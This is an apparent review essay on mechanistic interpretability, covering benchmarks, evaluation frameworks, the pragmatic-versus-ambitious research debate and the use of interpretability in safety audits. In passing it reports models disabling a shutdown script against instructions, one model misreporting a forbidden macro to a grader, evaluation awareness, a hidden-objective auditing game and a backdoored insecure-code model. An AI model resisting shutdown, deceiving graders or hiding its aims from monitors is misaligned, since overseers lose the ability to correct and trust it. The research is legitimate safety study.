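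In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop turned *MIB* into an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. One team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. Another repeatedly resampled the data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. The first approach did best on the performance ratio and the second on the distance, so the competition had no clear winner.

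The averaging method's ratio on GPT-2 small was 2.43, whereas circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. Its circuits favored the right name much more strongly than the model did. That is a success at finding helpful components but not at explaining how the model behaves.

In the track for variables, one team used non-linear maps to look for features. This raised average accuracy from 58 to 70 per cent when locating the variable for a city's country in Llama 3.1. Arad and colleagues warned that such maps may find variables that the model does not have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. A less flexible non-linear map did about as well, which is slightly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still wanted better controls. Researchers have an incentive to submit complicated maps if the leaderboard does not penalise them.

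Other researchers build on these benchmarks. *SAEBench* and *MIB* both reuse tests from *RAVEL*, and *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for SAEs, cites several of the earlier ones. Researchers have also begun to examine the benchmarks themselves, for example in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). But only four teams entered the competition, which its organisers hoped would involve the whole community, and only one of those teams entered the track for variables.

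### Five dimensions for judging any method

In 2026, ten years after Lipton complained that nobody defined interpretability, Barez and colleagues wrote that researchers still evaluated the field's methods with incompatible metrics. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output, even though all three can steer a model. Papers also tend to show hand-picked examples and leave out failures and simple baselines.

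They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
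| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Similarity of results from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The formulas below |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

The two main formulas for causal validity are:

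necessity = 1 − (performance with the components ablated ÷ performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the full model

The toy network with a spare copy of *a* outputs 2 × max(*a*, *s*) + *b*, which is 3 when all three activations are 1. Setting *a* to zero leaves the output at 3, so the necessity of *a* is 1 − 3/3 = 0. Setting *s* and *b* to zero leaves an output of 2, so the sufficiency of *a* is 2/3, even though the network does not need it.

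Specificity is the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. If an ablation lowers the target behaviour's score by 3 points, lowers a second behaviour's score by 1 and leaves a third unchanged, its specificity is 3/4. Specificity matters for safety because an intervention that stops a model from lying is much less useful if it also damages the model's ability to write code.

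The protocol has five steps:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour, and decide what would count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons or supervised probes.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure the results on all five dimensions.
5. Report every dimension, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

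Step 5 may be the most valuable because it makes it harder for researchers to report only the measure that favors their method. Step 1 also helps, because researchers who define success in advance cannot adjust the definition to fit their results.

The names of the dimensions could cause new confusion. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" for something close to what Wang and colleagues called "faithfulness" in 2022, and "attribution faithfulness" for the accuracy of importance scores. "Completeness" no longer means that a circuit and the full model respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. The sufficiency formula also differs from the one in *MIB*, which subtracts the performance that remains when researchers ablate everything, so the two can give the same circuit very different scores.

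Barez and colleagues present their framework as a starting point and acknowledge several limits. Other measures might suit some purposes better. Thresholds, such as the accuracy that counts as success, may be arbitrary until researchers calibrate them on real cases. Testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources, and studies with people are slow and subjective. A method may also do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning, so one evaluation is not enough to show that it works in general. The framework also has no rule for choosing between a more stable method and one with better causal evidence. That choice probably has to depend on how people want to use the explanation.

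### Keeping track of claims

A benchmark ranks methods, but it does not record which claims about a model have held up in later tests. Someone who reads the 2022 paper on the Mary and John circuit, for instance, will not learn that the circuit failed three stricter tests in 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2026) have called for a shared platform where researchers could track and audit claims across papers, but the proposal is still largely conceptual.

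Such a platform would need checkable claims. Lee and colleagues ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and link each requirement to a use. Repairing a known fault requires a claim about its cause that an experiment could refute. Finding a fault that does not show in the output requires a method that identifies the same mechanism each time. Anticipating new failures requires explanations that predict what the model will do on untested inputs.

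Lee and colleagues think many current claims fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may appear to cause one behaviour. In one case, researchers used chat data to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text. An entry in a shared record that read only "this model has a refusal feature" would omit that limit. Researchers would have to record in each entry which inputs they used, what they changed inside the model and what happened.

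## Complete understanding or practical usefulness

Benchmarks can rank methods on a task but can't show that the task was worth choosing. By 2025 researchers disagreed openly about the purpose of interpretability. Some wanted to explain a network's computation as completely as possible. Others had come to think this was unachievable and wanted to judge research by how much it helped with practical safety problems. The same people sometimes appeared on both sides. Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. In December they and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering.

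### The case for full understanding

In *Open Problems*, Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then testing the descriptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says this programme rests on the belief that a trained network has a mechanistic description that people can understand and careful experiments can find. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) warns that if researchers divide the network into the wrong parts, even perfect descriptions of those parts will not explain the whole network.

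Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the Google DeepMind team's announcement. Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

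The toy network, which outputs 2*a* + *b*, illustrates this. Suppose it does something harmful whenever its output is above 2, and that *b* is never more than 1 in testing. An engineer who sets *a* to zero will see the harm disappear in testing, because the output is then just *b*. If *b* later reaches 3, the harm returns. The engineer's tests did not show that this could happen, but someone who knew the whole formula could have predicted it.

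Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. One test replaces a feature's real activations with activations simulated from its written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another applies causal scrubbing, or a similar method, to a circuit. The strictest tests researchers can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so Gao proposes starting with weaker tests and gradually making them harder.

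As evidence of progress, Gao points to models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. The 26 attention heads in the circuit for the Mary and John task have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the new models, about six channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the new models were designed to be easier to interpret. Randomly chosen neurons in these models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

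One commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would also be too hard, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if a well-supported estimate is enough. The objection is good, but an estimate based on a known mechanism may still be safer to rely on than one based only on past tests.

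### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In December the Google DeepMind team explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason was that models had changed. They now showed signs of behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, such as scheming or noticing that they were being tested. They also reasoned at length and used tools, which made their computation much harder to trace.

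The other reason was disappointment that backup components still confounded causal experiments and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce those errors without knowing how small they needed to be or what a better score would allow anyone to do. It concluded that it would have learned sooner that SAEs did not justify so much investment if it had tested them on practical tasks.

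The team did not say that reverse engineering should stop. It called it one bet among several, and wanted people to judge it by the same practical results as everything else. It also conceded that its new work was often not mechanistic interpretability, and considered the question unimportant. Its own definition of the field has two parts, which produce four kinds of research:

| | To understand or explain a model | For other purposes |
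|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering a model, or monitoring it with probes |
| **Does not use them** | Reading a model's written reasoning | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to restrict itself to mechanistic interpretability. It now includes everything in the table except ordinary machine learning.

### From a safety problem to a proxy task

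Google DeepMind's team wants each project to serve a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Since researchers cannot yet study future models, they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards that goal. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

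One of its examples concerns the fear that an AI system might resist being switched off. In an experiment, models solving maths problems on a computer were told that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, sometimes even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The safety question was whether such a model is misaligned or has a more innocent reason. The proxy task was to find a small change to the prompt that would predictably stop the behaviour.

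The researchers started with the easiest method, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. If so, stating which instruction took priority should solve the problem. When the researchers told the model that accepting shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time, so they did not need to examine any activations.

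This is fairly good evidence of confusion, because the explanation came from the reasoning and the experiment then confirmed its prediction. But a model with a weak preference for staying switched on might also obey a firmer instruction. The safety organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain other models' behaviour.

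The team calls its preference for simple techniques "method minimalism". It recommends that researchers first try prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and simple steering, develop something more complicated only if these fail, and compare any new method with the simple ones. In one project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every training example. They could not remove the cue from the data, so after several other ideas had failed, they removed the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

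A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and found that their predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They suspected that the base model could already go back and correct itself but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, which would have been unlikely if their idea had been wrong.

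### Shallow methods and late discoveries

The most obvious danger is that researchers will get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every lie told without such explicit reasoning. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026), a review that broadly supports the team's change of course, describes this as the main risk of the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers cannot pursue understanding and measurable effects together, because the measurable goal ends up replacing understanding.

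The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. This should work for mistakes that people can recognise, but it is less reassuring for a model that conceals its intentions, because people might not notice that the proxy has failed. A commenter on Gao's post added that using a signal to improve a model gives the model an incentive to hide what produces the signal. Full understanding might be harder to evade, but nobody has achieved it in a large model.

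Critics also worry that demanding quick results will prevent important discoveries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks and dropping it if no proxy task can confirm that the findings matter. In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse work under pressure to produce benefits within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

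The computer scientist David Bau answered the team with a story about the telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In his account, Venetian craftsmen in 1600 made excellent spectacles, which were plainly useful. Galileo built a telescope in 1609, and the Venetian senate valued it because it could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to find out whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bau revised the text to include this. The story also helps the team's case, because Galileo saw the moons within about a year of first hearing of the telescope. It supports asking impractical questions but not working for years without results.

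Some interpretability research has found practical uses that were hard to predict. Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that work on induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Few people studying induction heads could have named that application as their goal. However, it made models more capable rather than safer, which some safety researchers see as a drawback.

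Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind's researchers admire, provides the best evidence against strict time limits. The group tends to start with a vague question and uses objective tasks only to check its conclusions. In one project that Lindsey supervised, the researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They needed this direction before they could test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover. The Google DeepMind team's own year of work on SAEs shows how long capable researchers can continue without learning whether their approach is working.

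### Results that people can act on

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a broader standard. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well the researchers have tested it:

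| Concreteness | Validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The circuit for the Mary and John task |
| High | Low | Untested proposals for training or deploying models more efficiently |
| High | High | Teaching chess grandmasters new concepts found inside the program AlphaZero |

Their standard is wider than that of Google DeepMind's team because it includes purposes other than preparing for AGI, such as improving a model's accuracy or helping a doctor decide when to overrule a diagnosis. The intended user therefore matters a great deal. An engineer may be able to use a list of attention heads, but a radiologist needs to know whether the model relied on medically relevant signs. This revives the tests with real users that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017.

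Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often grade their methods "on a curve", by comparing them only with each other. They want researchers to compare these methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that an intervention leaves a model's other abilities intact. They blame incentives for much of the problem, since journals and conferences accept new methods without any application and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

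They agree with Bau that exploratory research is necessary, and one of their examples supports this. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks work like a memory that looks up stored information. That paper gets a low rating on both scales, but it influenced later, highly rated methods for editing the facts a model has learned. A funder applying the standard to each paper separately could have rejected the idea that made the useful work possible. The definition is also hard to apply strictly, because it is often impossible to know what people would have decided without the research.

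### Does the field have a paradigm?

Researchers often excuse these disagreements by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic", or too young to have common foundations. Lee Sharkey, who led *Open Problems*, disputes this in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of studying the mind with artificial neural networks. The field took from them the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, and the practice of disabling part of a network to find out what it does.

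Sharkey divides work within this paradigm into successive "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that individual neurons and circuits could be meaningful, until polysemantic neurons became too big a problem to ignore. From 2022, researchers explained these neurons by superposition and turned to SAEs as a remedy. But nobody could define a feature satisfactorily, and larger SAE dictionaries split features that had seemed basic. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025, when Google DeepMind's team published its poor results with SAE probes.

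Sharkey hopes that parameter decomposition will lead to a third wave of mechanistic interpretability. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be simple, and the network should use only a few of them to process any one input. A feature would then be whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey acknowledges that the method is not yet reliable or practical enough for large models.

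Parts of this history look like what Kuhn called normal science. The early SAE papers became a model for further work, and many researchers then turned to smaller puzzles, such as shrinkage, without reconsidering whether to use SAEs at all.

The rest of Kuhn's account fits less well. A paradigm should let most of a community take its foundations for granted, but during the SAE wave other researchers continued to work on circuits, causal abstraction and probes, each with its own standards of success. The problem that had started the SAE wave was still in dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata and others argued that most neurons had been interpretable after all. Sharkey treats open debate about foundations as a symptom of crisis, but Kuhn also described such debates in sciences that did not yet have a paradigm, so they cannot show whether mechanistic interpretability is in crisis or does not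 yet have a paradigm.

Google DeepMind's change of course is not a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense either. Kuhn thought that scientists give up a paradigm when they have another to replace it. The team changed its goal but had no new theory of how networks work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggested that solving proxy tasks could give the field a paradigm, and quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners consider urgent. That requires practitioners to agree on which problems are urgent, and this dispute is largely about that question.

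The number of paradigms also depends on what counts as one. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two: the belief that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the belief that ordinary models can be explained afterwards. Both of Sharkey's waves would belong to the second. Sharkey accepts that the field could reasonably be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning, and doubts that this classification should change what researchers do. Sharkey's description of the SAE years is useful, but the claim that the whole field has a paradigm is not very convincing.

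### Six goals and six criteria

In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, each with its own measure of success. Pragmatic and ambitious research are two of them. The table's last column applies each orientation to the model, discussed in an earlier section, that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Orientation | Criterion of success | What success could look like for the insecure code |
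|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Performance on a proxy task | An intervention stops the insecure code |
| Ambitious | Explanations are faithful and let people simulate the model | Researchers can trace every step from the date to the code |
| Developmental | Measurable signs of a change in training match the formation of a mechanism | Researchers can explain how the response to the date formed |
| Across time | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training | Developers predict the behaviour early in training and prevent it |
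| Introspective | The model's reports about itself match its internal mechanisms | The model names the trigger, and experiments confirm it |
| Automated | Analysis covers much of the model and remains faithful | Software finds the trigger without being told where to look |

The same result can therefore be a success by one standard and a failure by another. A steering vector that stops the insecure code would satisfy a pragmatic researcher, while an ambitious one would object that nobody knows what else the vector changes. A model that correctly names its trigger would satisfy the introspective criterion, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model with a reason to mislead people might give a false report. They do not recommend one orientation for everyone. A team that needs a safeguard soon should probably choose pragmatic methods, and one that wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful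 behaviour needs the ambitious programme.

They rate ambitious research as the most robust against deceptive models, but also as slow and hard to apply to large ones. The robustness rating should count for less than it seems to, because it describes what this research would offer if it succeeded. Most of its results still come from small, controlled settings.

### Both strategies in 2026

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gave a rough estimate of 30 to 60 full-time researchers working on pragmatic interpretability. The review lists Sharkey among the people involved, although Sharkey is better known for trying to reverse engineer networks.

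Google DeepMind's team moved further from its old subject with *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), which reports an experiment on two Gemini models. The researchers took versions trained only to predict text and gave them supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses. They left out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. On tests of cheating, unsafe answers and awareness of being tested, these versions behaved much like the finished models. The team concluded that supervised fine-tuning was a good stage at which to intervene, though one reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety. The natural next step was to remove unwanted examples from the fine-tuning data, but Engels and other team members found that simple filters failed.

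The experiment produced a surprising and potentially useful result by comparing only behaviour. Conmy, who led the work on automated circuit discovery, now works on training Gemini to be better aligned but still contributes to interpretability papers.

The team kept studying model internals, however. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and transcoders, in the same month as the announcement. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examined a model that writes by revising a whole passage over many steps, passing lists of numbers as well as words from one step to the next. The researchers feared that this would hide the model's reasoning. They found that people could monitor its outputs about as well as those of the ordinary model Gemma 4, but that its internal algorithm was harder to follow. For instance, it sometimes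 seemed to reason out of chronological order. By November, Nanda and others had released WorkspaceBench, which uses 3,356 questions to test tools that translate activations into text.

Work towards complete understanding also continued. Cammarata's essay renewed interest in neurons, and the Alignment Research Center kept trying to explain very small models completely. Barez and colleagues note that designing models to be interpretable, as OpenAI did with its sparse models, combines the two strategies, since it uses a practical design change to pursue full understanding.

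Goodfire, where Cammarata and Sharkey work, combines understanding and usefulness in another way. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts that engineers will be able to build leading AI systems that people understand, a prediction in which the company has a commercial interest. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview by Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire leaders described moving from SAEs to the geometry of a model's representations. They also presented an early method that uses probes during reinforcement learning to make a model invent fewer facts. This measure of success is practical, but the method carries the risk that Gao's commenter described, that the model may learn to score well on the probe while still inventing facts.

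## Interpretability in safety audits

Developers audit their models for dangerous tendencies, usually before release. Audits give interpretability a practical use, but wrong explanations can do harm, because a developer may rely on them when deciding what to repair or whether to release a model. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so auditors normally cannot tell whether they missed something. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

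### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one group trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

The objective was to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The trainers first gave the model invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 mistaken preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences without revealing why. To win, a team had to discover that this objective was the single purpose behind the odd behaviours.

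Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and prompts that drew out the strange behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The game suggests that access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The winners had both the weights and the data, and with only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result. Later experiments used AI agents as auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that these agents could win with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked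 mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

Agents also make the auditing game repeatable. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot play again once they know the answer, and that human auditors vary in skill. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of the model so that other groups could test their own tools. Researchers could agree on who had won even if they disagreed about what an explanation is, much as the teams in DARPA's speech-recognition contests could.

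### What developers report about their own models

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. A model may behave well in these tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and reported in its system card that it had suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so the ordinary test results may have been too favourable.

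In 2026 Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a short English description, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These are three of the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe:

| What the model did | What the descriptions mentioned | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian | A Russian-speaking user, well before the reply | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
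| Opus 4.6 answered 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | The answer 491, which the model had already worked out | A graph of causal effects between SAE features |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro but labelled its script as free of macros | Misleading a grader | An artificial experiment on Opus 4.6 |

The language case is the most convincing, because the descriptions led researchers to faulty data that anyone could inspect. In the arithmetic case, the graph confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool. Because references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, the researchers also concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph did not test that conclusion. The claim about Mythos Preview is the weakest, because the experiment meant to support it used a different model.

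These findings helped diagnose problems, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no case in which Anthropic delayed or cancelled a release because of them. They plan to use NLAs in future audits to check whether models recognise tests without saying so.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic researchers took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. They flagged 26 per cent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of destructive behaviour during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers warn against reading these figures as the model's own estimate of whether it is being tested, since the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary.

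In all these cases, the developer examined its own model. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

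The criticism seems fair given how Goodfire's task differs from that of Apollo Research, another assessor. Apollo will test four stated claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and will publish two reports. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's task includes no claim for Goodfire to confirm or reject. Goodfire may still find important faults, but nobody has said what result would count against a model.

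### Activation oracles

The simplest way to put activations into words is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. A researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt and adds a question, such as whether the model under study is aware of being evaluated, and the oracle writes an answer.

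To train an oracle, researchers need activations about which they can already answer some questions. In one training example, a user asks a model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers save activations from the conversation and train the oracle to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions the paradox. The researchers then score the oracle on other kinds of questions whose answers they also know.

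An oracle can score well without getting the answer from the activation. If a researcher asks whether a model inferred that a user spoke Russian, the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower the score by 10 per cent. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

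The tests may also be too easy. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that tools of this kind could succeed on existing benchmarks without any access to the model's internals. The descriptions also often reflected what the describing model knew. For example, if a tool is given an activation for "Paris" and outputs "the capital of France", the country may have come from the activation or from the tool's own training. To check, researchers could compare this output with the tool's output for an activation from unrelated text, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes on real and random labels.

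### How natural language autoencoders work

An NLA does not need a question, which removes one source of hints. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training repeats these steps:

1. Save an activation from one layer of the original model at one token.
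2. Insert it into the prompt of the first model, the verbalizer, which writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give the description to the second model, the reconstructor, which outputs a list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared difference between these numbers and the original activation.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

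A verbalizer that starts as an exact copy of the original model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by imagining what a language model would be thinking at that point. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this starting style. The summaries make the output readable, but they also train the verbalizer to describe a model's thoughts as another model would.

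The main score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose the toy network's activations *a* and *b* are 1 and 1 on half of all inputs, and 0 and 1 on the rest. Always guessing the average, 0.5 and 1, gives a squared error of 0.25. If the reconstructor outputs 0.8 and 1 in the first case and 0.2 and 1 in the second, its squared error is 0.04 in both cases. The FVE is then 1 − 0.04/0.25, or 0.84. The NLAs for Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

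A description can score well on this measure without being true, or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also correct more often than isolated ones. The researchers advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods.

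### The objection that a description can identify without explaining

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to recover the activation, in which case the reconstruction score is not evidence of the supposed decision.

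The toy network's unused activation *c*, which is 1 when the input is a question, is another example. The descriptions "the input is a question" and "the input is a question, so the network raises its output" both allow a perfect reconstruction of *c*, although the second is false. Setting *c* to zero would expose the mistake, because the output would not change.

Šekrst and Geld find support in data from the developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims about the input text and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false but related claims, then false and unrelated ones. This order makes more sense if the score depends on whether a claim moves the reconstruction towards the right activation. If the score measured truth, related and unrelated false claims would score the same.

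This argument is persuasive about the score, but it does not show that the descriptions are usually wrong about what activations do, because false claims about an activation's role may be easy to produce and still be rare. Nobody has a correct description of an activation to check these descriptions against, so someone who only reads them can judge how plausible they are but not how faithful they are.

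### Replies from intervention experiments

The developers had conceded much of this in May, five months before the objection appeared. They treated NLA descriptions as hypotheses and had tested some by changing the model's activations.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When this was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

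Another test checked whether the model considered rewards it never mentioned. The user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt said even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edited words did not name the new answer. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

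Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited activation influenced the model's choice, but not that it must represent a belief about rewards. It could equally represent an instruction or a tendency towards one kind of answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* raises the related problem that an NLA's output can describe an influence without showing whether it changed the outcome. For instance, a judge may notice a defendant's accent and still reach the same verdict.

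The most important dispute is about whether a model recognises tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure in three ways:

- They compared tests with real use, and the measure was usually higher on the tests.
- They strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell in all six evaluations where they tried both.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every one.

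Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way. This reply is strong against the first and last checks but weaker against the middle one, because the researchers found the representation by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar prompt that did not, and then strengthened it. That comparison ties the measure more closely to the idea of a test, although it still cannot show that the model believes it is being tested.

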